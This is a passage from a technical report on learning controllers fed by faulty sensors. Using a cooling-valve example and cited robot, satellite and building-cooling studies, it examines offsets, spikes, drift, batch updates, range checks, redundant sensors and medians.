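The team then disturbed the walker at random moments, on average once every 50 time steps, or about every six footsteps. A spike replaced the hip angle with a random value between −90° and 90°, as a worn potentiometer might. A push changed the speed of the standing leg by roughly 25% to 100%. A late sample made the previous action last twice as long. In some runs the learner *rejected* each disturbance by skipping the update and clearing its traces. The simulation signalled every disturbance to the learner, so these runs measured the benefit of rejecting outliers without the difficulty of detecting them.

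| Disturbance | Once per 50 steps | Once per 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor spike | No detectable effect | Worse walking, and worse still with rejection |
| Late sample | No detectable effect | Slightly worse walking, and much slower learning with rejection |
| Push | About half the performance, fully restored by rejection | No test |

The pushes did the most harm even though the sensors measured them correctly. A push could throw the walker into an unfamiliar state from which it fell, and the learner then penalized the good actions that came just before. No opposite error followed to cancel this one. The learner could also overcome the pushes without rejection if its learning rate fell slowly, which let it average over more experience but made it learn more slowly. A low learning rate would also delay adaptation to wear, so the team preferred a constant one for a real robot.

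Rejecting frequent spikes backfired for two reasons. The learner had to clear its traces every five steps on average, which slowed learning. It also got no practice at walking with a sensor that often failed, which the tests required. Schuitema and colleagues considered one spike per five steps unrealistic, but a cable working loose could plausibly produce that rate for a while.

### An error in every reading

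The spikes were harmless largely because each one was followed by a correct reading. A sensor with a constant offset never supplies one. Suppose the valve's sensor develops an offset of +1 °C while E is correct at 10. The controller now calculates

new E = (10u + 1)/u = 10 + 1/u

and, because u = 5/E, each new estimate is 10 plus a fifth of the old one.

| Cycle | Estimate E | Valve opening | True drop | Sensor reading |
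|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.500 | 5.00 °C | 6.00 °C |
| 2 | 12 | 0.417 | 4.17 °C | 5.17 °C |
| 3 | 12.4 | 0.403 | 4.03 °C | 5.03 °C |
| 4 | 12.48 | 0.401 | 4.01 °C | 5.01 °C |
| Final value | 12.5 | 0.400 | 4.00 °C | 5.00 °C |

The equipment has been overheating since the second cycle, but learning appears to have succeeded by every figure available to the controller. The estimate has settled, the reading is exactly on target, and the controller's predictions match its measurements.

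A sensor that reads 25% high leads to the same result. It reads a drop of 12.5u when the true drop is 10u, so after one update the controller gets E = 12.5, opens the valve by 0.4 and reads a drop of 5 °C when the true drop is 4 °C.

An ordinary feedback controller that adjusted the valve until the sensor read 5 °C would make the same error and stop at 0.4. Only a valve fixed at 0.5 would have kept the room cool. Once someone repairs the sensor, the feedback controller receives a reading of 4 °C and opens the valve, but a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 still has E = 12.5 and needs five updates before the drop is above 4.3 °C again. A large policy network that had trained on false readings for months might need far more updates.

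*Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is named for this condition, in which learning proceeds normally or converges while its result stays systematically away from the real goal. The paper shows mathematically that a persistent error can move the point where learning settles even when all the usual conditions for convergence hold. A falling training error or a steady estimate is therefore evidence that the learner has adapted to its data, but not that the data were right.

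### When the reward is wrong

The offset would also mislead a reinforcement learner that ignored E and pursued reward. If its reward is minus the squared gap between the reading and 5 °C, then with the offset the correct opening of 0.5 gives a reward of −1 and the wrong opening of 0.4 gives 0, so the learner will settle on 0.4. A different reward, such as one based on the temperature of the equipment itself, would expose the mistake.

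Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot on correct rewards, then added a fixed error directly to the reward and let training continue. The robot's true performance fell while its policy kept updating without any numerical breakdown. They did not establish that the policy had settled, so the experiment shows a policy still learning in the wrong direction, not a stable wrong answer like the valve's.

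Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, analysed Q-learning when only some of the rewards are wrong. Q-learning is closely related to the Delft method and values the next state by its best available action. In their setting, each reward has a probability ε of being replaced by an arbitrary number. They proved that no learner can avoid an error of order √ε in the learned values, however much data it collects.

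The unavoidable error grows with the square root of the share of corrupted rewards because genuine rewards can also be rare and extreme. Suppose 1% of the rewards lie 10 standard deviations above the rest. They raise the average by 0.1 standard deviations, and the learner cannot distinguish faults from real events that should count. Cutting the share of corrupted rewards by three quarters therefore only halves this error.

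A bad sensor often corrupts the observed next state along with the reward. Both r and Q(s′, a′) are then wrong in the formula for δ, and the error can accumulate because later updates build on earlier estimates. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) gives a method that keeps the final error small, though not zero, in this case too. Its guarantees assume that bad data arrive at random and make up less than half of all data, so they do not apply to an offset or a scale fault, which corrupts every reading.

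### Is it the sensor or the plant?

The valve controller could look for an offset by changing its model. Instead of assuming that the reading is proportional to the opening, it would fit a straight line

reading = E · u + c

where E is the slope and c is the intercept, the reading to expect with the valve shut. This takes at least two valve positions. At openings of 0.5 and 0.6 the true drops are 5 and 6 °C, and a sensor with an offset of 1 °C reads 6 and 7. The line through these points has a slope of 10 and an intercept of 1. A shut valve cannot cool the air, so the intercept must be a sensor error. The controller subtracts it and opens the valve by 0.5, as it should.

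At the same openings, the sensor with the scale fault reads 6.25 and 7.5. These readings give a slope of 12.5 and an intercept of 0, the same as a perfect sensor would give with a stronger coil. Readings at other valve positions would fit the same line, so the controller still needs a second sensor or a calibration to tell the two cases apart.

Even the offset can be identified only if the valve shuts completely. If the closed valve leaks enough chilled water to cool the air by 1 °C, a perfect sensor also gives a slope of 10 and an intercept of 1. The correct opening is then 0.4, because the leak supplies 1 °C of the required 5 °C, whereas it is 0.5 if the sensor is at fault. The data are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on what the engineer assumed when writing the model.

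Noise also makes the intercept harder to estimate, because the intercept lies far from the openings that the controller tried. With noise of 1 °C, estimating it to within about 0.25 °C takes roughly 2,000 readings, half at each opening.

### Robots that learned with faulty sensors

In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) trained simulated robot arms to copy human demonstrations, such as picking up a can, after adding random noise to the object's recorded position. The noise averaged to zero but still changed what the policies learned. Noise in a policy's input, unlike noise in the result it predicts, weakens the learned response to that input. Statisticians call this *regression dilution*, and collecting more of the same data does not remove it.

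In these arms the weakening was useful at first. People steer the arm towards the object, so the arm's own position gives a hint about where the object is. The policies combined this hint with the reading and gave the reading a weight of

V / (V + s²)

where s² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the error in the hint. In one task the noise had a standard deviation of 12 mm and the policies behaved as if the hint were accurate to about 6.5 mm, which gives a weight of 0.23. If the reading moved by 10 mm, the policy responded as if the object had moved by only 2.3 mm.

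Malili then tested the policies with a constant offset that was absent from their training, and much of the protection was lost. In operation the policy moves the arm, so the arm's position reflects the false readings the policy has already followed and no longer reflects a person's view of the object. Until the gripper touches something, an offset produces the same data as an object that really is somewhere else. All 15 policies that passed the study's quality checks followed the offset more closely than their weights implied, and eight followed it fully.

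Training with the fault present does not always solve the problem. In *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025), Zhang, Peng and Bai used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each type of sensor error, then tested it under the same type. The task was to turn a simulated 25 kg satellite until its antenna pointed within 10° of a target. With random noise of 0.1 °/s in the gyroscope, which measures rotation speed, the antenna spent 98.6% of the time within 10° of the target, about the same as with a perfect gyroscope. With a constant error of the same typical size, redrawn for each training episode, the policy could not control the satellite. With slow drift, it could do so only at the smallest of three settings, which was a hundredth of the largest.

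Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy encountering too few different constant errors, since each episode contains many samples of the noise but only one constant error. Another explanation is that the policy could not identify which error was present in each episode. If it chose its action from the current readings alone, as a plain feed-forward network does, more episodes might have taught it to compromise between the possible errors but not to correct the one present.

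The same satellite did learn to cope with a large error that stayed constant throughout training. Its attitude sensor was misaligned by 15°, 18° and 21° about three axes, and its thrust was noisy, but the antenna still spent 98.4% of the time near the target. The reward almost certainly depended on the antenna's true direction, because a reward based on the misaligned sensor's readings would have trained the satellite to point the antenna in the wrong direction. A simulator can easily supply a reward based on the true direction, but a real satellite would need to use something like the strength of the radio signal from Earth.

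Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, found even less harm from training on faulty data. They used recordings of a humanoid robot's movements to train a network that corrects the motors in a simulator, then trained a walking policy in the corrected simulator. In simulated tests, they repeated the training with recordings in which the tilt sensor was off by a fixed 0.5°, 1° or 2°, or in which a filter had smoothed and delayed the velocity readings. Between 97.1% and 100% of the robots stayed up for 20 seconds, and their errors in following commands were within about 15% of the errors after training on clean recordings.

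The design probably explains much of this. The correction network's inputs are joint speeds and the gaps between commanded and actual joint positions, so the tilt reading enters only through the starting pose of each replayed movement. The walking policy then learns in a simulator, where the reward does not come from the faulty sensor. The learning also took place offline, on existing recordings, so a policy trained on one batch of bad data did not collect the next batch, as it would in online learning.

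### Repairing a policy during operation

Of these recent tests, the one in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is closest to online learning. The policies were trained on clean data, and the fault appeared only in operation. The policies then had to keep learning from the faulty readings without a reward or an expert to correct them.

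The controller is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that each propose an action and give a variance for it. During training, each network receives readings from a different random selection of the sensors. The controller combines the proposals, giving more weight to those with low variance. After every step, the software adjusts each network to bring its proposals closer to the combined action. If one sensor fails, the networks that do not use it still propose sensible actions, and the others learn from them.

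Lemmel and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot. Adding a constant 0.1 to the reading of one leg's angle stopped the robot from walking. Ensembles whose networks each received readings from 50% or 70% of the sensors recovered nearly all their performance over 100 episodes with learning switched on, but remained unable to walk without it. Ensembles whose networks all received every reading did not recover even with learning, because the fault affected all of them at once and their combined action was a bad training example for each. When the researchers replaced another joint reading with a constant zero, the robot only partly recovered.

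In another test, noise in two sensors of a simulated running robot grew steadily, and the robot travelled further before collapsing if the policy kept learning. So continuing to learn from a broken sensor can be better than stopping, if enough of the training signal comes from other sources. The cooling valve has only one sensor, so dividing its readings among several networks would give them nothing to compare.

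The method also depends on a network giving a high variance when it is wrong. A wrong network with a low variance would pull the others towards its mistake. Lemmel and colleagues did not test the method on a physical robot, with faults that depend on the robot's own actions, or with simultaneous faults in several sensors of different types. A fault in a shared power supply or a hard fall could easily damage several sensors together.

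### A learner that hides a failing machine

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that retraining after every deviation may teach a model to compensate for a deteriorating machine. It gives the example of a camera whose mount has come loose. A robot could learn to allow for the shifted image, but the mount will keep moving. The right response is to tighten the mount and recalibrate the camera. New training data or a better policy may be justified if the robot instead keeps failing on a new shape of bottle cap that it sees correctly.

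The valve can hide a fault in this way even with a perfect sensor. Suppose dirt gradually reduces the coil's strength from 10 to 8. With the valve fixed at 0.5, the drop would fall to 4 °C and somebody would notice. The learner instead opens the valve to 0.625 and keeps the drop at 5 °C, as intended. As more dirt builds up, the valve opens further, until it is fully open at a strength of 5. After that, the valve can't compensate for any further loss and the cooling fails. The learner keeps the room cool for much longer than the fixed valve would have, but the first visible symptom comes when the coil has lost half its strength.

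The fault can still be detected while the controller adapts to it, because the estimate E has been falling from 10 to 5, and anyone who checked it could have ordered a cleaning. *Adaptive Controller For Simultaneous Spacecraft Attitude Tracking And Reaction Wheel Fault Detection* (2025) applies this idea to reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. Its controller compensates for weak wheels while estimating the health of each one. In two simulated cases, the estimates were close to 100% for the working wheels and close to the true values for the degraded ones. In another case, the estimates for the healthy wheels were less accurate, possibly because the simulation included disturbances that the controller's design had left out.

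This works because each estimated number has a physical meaning. A neural network's weights usually have none, so an engineer cannot diagnose a dirty coil from them. *Physical AI* recommends recording what the machine observed, what it intended to do and how it responded, along with its hardware and software versions, so that people can look for the cause before retraining the model.

Even a meaningful estimate can lead someone to blame the wrong part. The valve controller learns E = 8 when the coil is dirty, but also when the coil is clean and the sensor reads 20% low. In the second case, cleaning the coil would have no effect.

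## What does learning in batches protect against?

So far the valve controller has updated its estimate E after every reading, so a single bad reading could give it a bad estimate. If it averages a whole batch of readings before updating, random errors partly cancel. Waiting also gives a person or a program time to check the readings and test the new policy before the data affect the valve.

### What an average removes

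With the valve at 0.5, the controller divides the measured drop by 0.5 to get E, which doubles any error in the reading. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C therefore gives E a standard deviation of 2. If E rises above about 11.6, the controller opens the valve too little, the air cools by less than 4.3 °C and the equipment overheats. When the valve starts at the correct opening, noise alone causes overheating after about one reading in five.

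Averaging a batch of 25 independent readings at the same opening divides the standard deviation of the drop by the square root of 25, which reduces it to 0.2 °C. The standard deviation of E falls to 0.4, so noise pushes E above 11.6 only about once in 40,000 batches.

Readings taken close together often share part of their error. If one reading has standard deviation s and every pair of readings has correlation r, the variance of the mean of N readings is

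r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/N

The second term shrinks as the batch grows, but the first does not, so the variance can't fall below r·s². With a correlation of 0.1, a batch of 25 leaves E with a standard deviation of 0.74, and even an infinitely large batch would leave 0.63. The correlation usually weakens as readings get further apart in time, so 25 readings spread over a day reduce the variance more than 25 taken in quick succession.

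Averaging reduces the effect of an outlier but doesn't remove it. A spike that adds 25 °C to one reading moves the mean of 25 readings by 1 °C. The table compares learning from averaged readings with learning from every reading.

| | Update after every reading | Update after 25 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate E after the spike | 60 | 12 |
| True drop under that estimate | 0.83 °C | 4.17 °C |
| Cycles until the next update | 1 | 25 |
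| Missing cooling, added up over those cycles | 4.2 °C | 20.8 °C |

The batch makes the error in cooling five times smaller but makes it last 25 times as long. This is better for equipment that fails at the first severe overheating, but may be worse for equipment that wears out with every hour above its limit. A batch of 31 or more would dilute this spike enough to keep the drop above 4.3 °C, and using a median would remove almost all of the spike's effect.

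Averaging does not reduce a constant offset. With an offset of 1 °C, E still rises towards 12.5, but each step now takes 25 cycles.

### Choosing a batch size that guarantees improvement

An engineer who knows the noise in the valve's sensor can calculate how many readings to collect. The calculation is harder for a reinforcement learner, because a policy change can do harm even when the data are good. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli's *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* (2017) shows how to choose the batch size and the size of the policy change together, so that each update very probably improves the policy.

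Their learner estimates a gradient, the rate at which the expected total reward rises as a policy parameter increases. It carries out N trial runs under the current policy, averages the N gradient estimates to get ĝ, and changes the parameter by α·ĝ, where α is the step size. The new policy can be worse than the old one if chance gives ĝ the wrong sign, or if the step is so large that it overshoots the best value. For a policy with one parameter, the improvement is, with high probability, at least

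α·(|ĝ| − ε)² − c·α²·(|ĝ| + ε)²

Here ε is a limit that the error in ĝ will probably not exceed, and c is a constant that depends on the range of the rewards and the randomness of the policy. The first term is the gain from moving in the right direction, after allowing for the error. The second is a penalty that grows faster than the gain as the step gets larger.

Averaging gives ε = d/√N, where d depends on how much the runs vary. A larger batch therefore guarantees a larger improvement, but all its runs use the old policy, which is a real cost if the learner is running a plant. Papini and colleagues maximise the guaranteed improvement per run, which gives approximately

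α = 0.158/c and N = 12.7·d²/ĝ²

The learner keeps collecting data until the possible error falls to about 28% of the estimated gradient. The step size stays constant while the batch size adapts. The gradient is small near the best policy, and each time it halves, the batch size quadruples.

The team first tested fixed settings on a simulated task with one policy parameter. With a step size of 0.0001 and moderately random actions, the share of updates that improved the policy rose from 51% with batches of 100 runs to 73% with 1,000 and 100% with 10,000. But with a step size of 0.001 and more random actions, the share fell from 50% with batches of 100 runs to 24% with 10,000. The simulation started close to the best parameter value, so this step was probably too large. An accurate gradient would then overshoot almost every time, while a poor one would sometimes barely move the parameter or,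 by luck, move it to a better value.

With the adaptive rule, every update improved the policy, even when the team set the permitted probability of error to 95%. The bounds are evidently very cautious, so they require a lot of data. The simulations used 30 million runs to tune a single number, which would take 285 years on a plant that completed one run every five minutes.

The guarantee also requires that rewards and inputs stay within known limits, that actions follow a normal distribution around the policy's choice, and that the average of the gradient estimates approach the true gradient as runs accumulate. A sensor with a constant offset breaks the last condition if the reward depends on its readings. With the offset in the valve's sensor, every update may improve the recorded reward and still make the cooling worse.

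### Learning without batches

Neural-network learners usually depend on batches even when their sensors work properly. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) removed the stored experience from three standard methods, DQN, SAC and PPO, so that each update used only the latest step. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, the methods performed close to random play across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. Small and moderate stores of experience also gave poor results.

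Learning in batches seems to protect against very large individual updates. Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* that a network learning to control a simulated humanoid may have to predict values from about −20 to 8,000 during training. A single step can therefore produce a very large error, which changes the network's weights directly when there is no other data to average it with. A spike in a sensor reading would have the same effect.

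Elsayed and colleagues replaced the batch with several other safeguards. Their method, Stream-X, rescales the inputs, the rewards and the signals inside the network to a standard range. It also limits each update. If h is the raw change calculated for a weight w, the software computes

m = max(β·m, |h|)

and then adds α·h/m to w. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) The number m follows the largest recent change and shrinks by the factor β at each step. Since |h| is never larger than m, no weight can move by more than α, however large the error. With the same settings on every task, the method often did about as well as methods that use batches.

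With α = 0.1, this limit would handle the cooling valve's 25 °C spike better than the batch did. E would rise from 10 to at most 10.1, and the air would still cool by about 4.95 °C. The spike would also leave m large for a while, so the controller would learn more slowly from the good readings that followed. But the limit restricts only how fast E changes, not its final value. An offset pushes E in the same direction every cycle, so after 17 or more cycles E could pass 11.6 and the equipment would overheat.

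The approach also works on real machines. Vasan and colleagues used a related method to train a robot arm and a small wheeled robot in a little over two hours each, while SAC failed on the arm even with batches of 100. Elsayed and colleagues had a four-legged robot learn to face a given direction for 11 hours in a laboratory where people came and went and daylight faded to dark. It had a persistent heading error after six hours, which had almost gone after ten. The robot's magnetometer supplied both the reward and the heading used to judge the result, so a constant error in that sensor would have made the robot face the wrong way without showing up in either.

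Vasan and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs more data than batch methods, because it uses each reading once and discards it. It is also sensitive to its settings. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a version meant to be steadier, which sets the step size by how much an update changes the network's output rather than its weights.

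### Using the pause: a trial in two buildings

A system that learns without batches loses the pause between policy updates as well as the averaging over many measurements. Laroche and Tachet des Combes describe the alternative, also known as *growing-batch* learning, in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*. In each round the learner collects data under a fixed policy, adds them to the data from earlier rounds, and trains the policy for the next round. Operators can test the new policy before using it. For example, the hotel system that retrains its valve policy each night first scores the new policy on data from Sundays held out from training.

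*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is an unusually frank account of a trial of this kind of learning on two working plants. DeepMind and Google ran the trial with Trane, a maker of building controls. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

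Every five minutes the system chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps to run. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use each choice would lead to, along with 24 measured quantities that had to stay within limits. The system generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discarded those likely to break a limit. From the rest it normally chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the ten networks disagreed. In 5% of decisions it explored, counting disagreement in a combination's favour because trying that combination would teach the networks more.

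The system retrained its networks every day on the data collected so far. It took one reading every five minutes, or only about 300 samples a day, and the facility manager expected it to match the existing controller within a few weeks.

The engineers had less than a year of data from the old controller, which followed fixed rules and rarely changed many of its settings. Networks trained on this data predicted energy use well without using the settings, much like the models that Lazic and colleagues trained on ordinary logs. Such a network is useless for choosing settings, and the problem doesn't show up in its prediction error. So the team used the pause to test the networks by changing one setting in a recorded situation, for example raising a chiller's target temperature by 0.5 °F, and comparing the change in predicted energy use with the change that cooling engineers and past data led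 them to expect. A combined score from a few dozen such comparisons became the main criterion for releasing a new model. To improve the score, the team selected the networks' inputs by hand and eventually trained only on data from the new system, though the old controller had supplied about ten times as much.

A test like this catches a model that has learned nothing about the controls, but is much less likely to catch a faulty sensor. A valve controller with E = 12.5 would pass, because it correctly predicts that a wider opening cools the air more, and by a plausible amount. Comparing the new estimate with the previous one would help if the fault was sudden. A jump from 10 to 12 is five times the normal scatter in a batch of 25, though an engineer who saw it would still have to find out whether the cause was a spike, an offset or a newly cleaned coil.

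To measure the energy savings, Luo and colleagues let the new system and Trane's controller run each plant on alternate days for three months. They ignored the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The new system used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex, and it stayed within its limits about as often as Trane's controller. The team had tuned Trane's controller beforehand, so the comparison was fairly demanding. In one test the savings grew over time, perhaps because of the additional data, but software fixes and cooler weather could also explain the growth. The trial was too short to test any part of the system separately, so it doesn't show how much the daily batches contributed.

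### What the sensors did during the trial

The two plants had most of the faults in this report's first table. In the historical and current data, the engineers found missing readings, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors, and sensors that used different units from the limits. They recalculated some of the bad data or inferred them from other measurements, and dropped the rest from the training set. The list of faults from the first plant made the second much quicker to check. During operation, automatic checks caught many problems, and the software filled short gaps with recent readings. But the team noticed some faults only through close monitoring, or after the building had returned control to Trane's system.

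Slow errors are harder to find by looking at one sensor. Each chiller had a thermometer at its outlet, and another thermometer measured the water in the pipe they all fed. When only one chiller was running, the two readings should have matched, apart from small differences due to the thermometers' positions, but they often didn't because the sensors had drifted. At one point somebody recalibrated the chiller thermometers, and their readings jumped. The recalibration was correct, but the same reading now corresponded to a different water temperature than it had in the learner's older data.

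The system also learned to work around a miscalibration. The water in the common pipe was supposed to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C), and warmer water saves energy. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so setting that chiller to 45 °F gave a pipe reading of 43 °F. The system learned to set it to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45 °F.

Luo and colleagues count this among the improvements the system discovered, and it was an improvement if the chiller's thermometer was wrong. But if the pipe's thermometer was reading 2 °F low, the water was really at 47 °F and above its limit. The networks had learned how the two readings related, but that relation is the same in both cases, so they could not use it to tell which thermometer was wrong. A correction like this can also become wrong after a repair. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's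 thermometer, a setting of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F until the networks learned the new relation.

### Later deployments

Live trials are still less common than simulations. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier review by Wang and Hong, in which only 11% of the studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested it in a real building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still uses the trial by Luo and colleagues as its example of commercial cooling, and describes it as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

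Some data-centre controllers go further and are trained offline or in simulation, so the pause between updates can last until somebody decides to replace the policy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a working data centre, using offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy entirely on existing records. Phaidra, which sells cooling controllers, trains its software in simulation before putting it on a real plant. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) reports that adaptive AI controls save 900 megawatt-hours a year at one of its data centres in Frankfurt. Energy savings alone are little evidence of how a controller copes with a bad sensor, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that studies of prediction models rarely measure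 even those savings.

### Slow reactions and old data

A batch delays good corrections as well as bad ones. Suppose the coil's strength falls from 10 to 8 just after the valve controller has begun a batch of 25. The valve stays at 0.5, the air cools by only 4 °C, and the equipment overheats until the batch ends, which takes about two hours with five-minute cycles. The original controller would have corrected E after one reading.

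Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, compared learning in batches with learning from each step as it came, after sudden changes to a simulated four-legged robot. When one leg jammed, the policy from earlier training reached its goal in only 6% of attempts. The best step-by-step method raised this to 97%, while PPO, which learns in batches, reached 49%. Batches may not fully explain PPO's lower result, because PPO calculated its updates with a common optimizer called Adam, and a step-by-step method that also used Adam reached only 19%. The successful step-by-step methods all limited the size of each update. On a task that required a robot arm to push a cube, the best of them recovered to 78% and then declined to about 20%.

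A system that learns in batches also has to keep a bad policy until the batch ends. Laroche and Tachet des Combes contrast this with online learning, where the next update can repair a bad policy promptly. They add that more data do not always produce a better policy, because some data are misleading. They model services whose users leave after a poor experience, which makes the next batch smaller. Similarly, the operator of a plant can switch off a bad controller, which then collects no further data. A policy that is too cautious to try anything new also limits learning, because the next batch only repeats what the learner already knows.

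Stored data create a longer-lasting problem, because a learner that retrains on its whole history reuses every undetected bad reading each time. Suppose the valve controller retrains daily on all its readings, weighting each day equally, and has 100 days of data from a faulty sensor that all give E = 12.5. A technician then repairs the sensor, and each new day gives E = 10. The average falls slowly, so the equipment keeps overheating for another 54 days. Deleting the bad data would solve this at once, but only if somebody knows when the fault began.

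Good data can also become misleading when the plant changes. Elsayed and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot on a floor that switched between high friction and almost none every two million steps. SAC, which kept its last million steps in memory, learned to move well at first, but its performance collapsed at the first switch and never properly recovered. Elsayed and colleagues' own method, which stored no past steps, recovered after every switch. Old data can explain SAC's collapse but not its lack of recovery, because by halfway through each period its memory held only data from the current floor condition. Smaller memories sometimes helped SAC but did not solve the problem.

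Discarding old data can lead to bursting if the plant then runs steadily for a long time. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control via Online Learning* (Nan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies a compromise to a real excavator arm and a soft robot arm. The learner trains a model of the machine on all its past data but bases each policy update on the latest run. It learned within hours and adapted when the load changed. However, old readings from a faulty sensor would still distort the model, which determines the direction of every policy update.

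## Can faulty readings be kept away from the learner?

Averaging over a batch reduces the effect of a bad reading but doesn't remove it. A controller can also screen its readings and discard or correct the bad ones before it learns from them. Screening works well on impossible readings but poorly on readings that are wrong but plausible, and it can discard correct readings that the learner needs.

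### Range checks

The simplest screen rejects any reading that is physically impossible. If the coil cannot cool the air by more than 10 °C with the valve fully open, a screen that accepts only readings from 0 to 10 °C stops the 25 °C spike. But when the true drop is 5 °C, it still accepts readings of 3.2 from a stuck sensor, 6.0 from an offset, 6.25 from a scale fault and 9.0 from a mix-up of units. It also accepts a one-cycle spike to 9 °C, which raises the estimate E to 18, and the air then cools by only 2.8 °C.

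The effect of a rejected reading also depends on how the software handles it. If the software discards the 25 °C reading, E stays at 10. If it replaces the reading with the nearest permitted value, 10 °C, the controller calculates E = 20 and the air cools by 2.5 °C.

Even a wide range is useful, because it limits the damage from any one reading. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a value far outside the range of ordinary noise is almost certainly corrupt. Rejecting such values limits the size of the remaining errors.

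A stuck sensor needs a different check. In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, Klymenko (2026) flags a sensor after six identical readings in a row. Noise normally prevents such repeats, but a healthy sensor that rounds heavily also repeats readings, so the software switches the check off for such sensors. The software detected 99.6% of stuck readings in simulated data, but only 62.5% when Klymenko added the same faults to recordings from eight real sensors, two of which rounded heavily.

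### A second sensor

If two thermometers in the same place differ by 1 °C, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. With three thermometers, the controller can use the middle value. Some buildings already have spare sensors. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues mention, for example, neighbouring air units that supply one shared space, each with its own thermometer.

The cross-check need not be another air thermometer. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also give the heat balance for a heating coil, in which the heat that the air gains equals the heat that the water loses. In a cooling coil the heat flows the other way:

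air flow × heat capacity of air × drop in air temperature = water flow × heat capacity of water × rise in water temperature

If the valve's sensor reads 6 °C for a true drop of 5 °C, the air appears to lose 20% more heat than the water gains. Checking the sensor this way requires a flow meter and two water thermometers, which can also fail. The check also stops working when moisture condenses on the coil, because condensation releases heat without lowering the air temperature.

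Klymenko proves that some faults cannot be identified without this kind of extra information. If the readings rise slightly each cycle, the true value may be rising or the offset may be growing. Both produce the same readings, so no algorithm that uses only those readings can do better than guess.

A second sensor that measures how fast the true value changes can show whether a drift comes from the main sensor or from the true value. The software adds up the measured changes and subtracts the total from the main reading. If the main sensor is drifting, the remainder grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of time. In Klymenko's simulations, the software attributed 2 of 207 detected drifts to the main sensor when it had only that sensor, and 198 of 213 when it had both. The second sensor never failed in these simulations, and it had a twentieth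 of the main sensor's noise.

Two sensors can also disagree when neither is broken. In the home heating and cooling trial reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the learner used the temperature of the air returning to the unit, while the thermostat that switched the unit on and off used its own, coarser sensor. The thermostat often stopped the unit early, so the learner received biased examples of what its commands did.

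### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A controller with one sensor can compare each reading with its own model's prediction. The valve controller's model always predicts a drop of 5 °C, because the controller sets u = 5/E. If the controller rejects readings more than 2 °C from this prediction, it excludes the 25 °C spike and the 9.0 reading caused by the wrong units, but it still admits readings of 3.2, 6.0 and 6.25 °C.

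A check on sudden jumps would also miss a slow drift at any useful threshold. Suppose the sensor's error grows by 0.01 °C per cycle. The learner adjusts E a little after every reading, so the readings never differ from the prediction by more than about 0.013 °C. The equipment begins to overheat after about 70 cycles, or about six hours at one cycle every five minutes. After 100 cycles, the error has reached 1 °C and the air cools by only about 4 °C.

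An engineer could keep a copy of E from the last calibration and compare the readings with that as well. The gap would then grow with the drift, but it would also grow if dirt built up on the coil. By Klymenko's proof, the engineer could not use the readings to distinguish the two causes.

Knowing how fast the plant can change helps identify sudden sensor faults. If a reading changes faster than the plant could, Klymenko's software attributes the change to the sensor. It correctly identified 99.1% of sudden offsets with this rule and none without it. Small offsets are still hard to identify. The software correctly attributed only 12–24% of detected offsets to the sensor when they were twice the size of the noise, compared with at least 97% when they were five times its size.

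Real plants sometimes change faster than the assumed limit. In the recordings with added faults, the software wrongly attributed 24 of 112 detected plant changes to the sensor, and false alarms rose to 3.6 an hour, from 0.22 in simulation. There were 46 an hour in separate recordings of a water rig whose operators had disturbed its valves and pumps. The software takes 40 seconds to assess each alarm, so at that rate a learner that discarded the readings taken during each assessment could lose up to half its data.

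### Medians in place of means

If one of 25 readings is a spike to 25 °C and the true drop is 5 °C, the spike moves the mean by 0.8 °C. With noise of 1 °C, it moves the median by only about 0.05 °C, and a larger spike would not move the median further. When the sensor works, however, the median is noisier than the mean, with a standard deviation about 25% larger for normally distributed readings.

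The median's error grows gradually as faults become more common. If 10 of the 25 readings are far too high, the median rises by about 0.95 °C, slightly more than the mean did after one spike. Once more than half are too high, the median is itself a faulty reading. If all the readings share a constant offset, the median shifts by the full offset.

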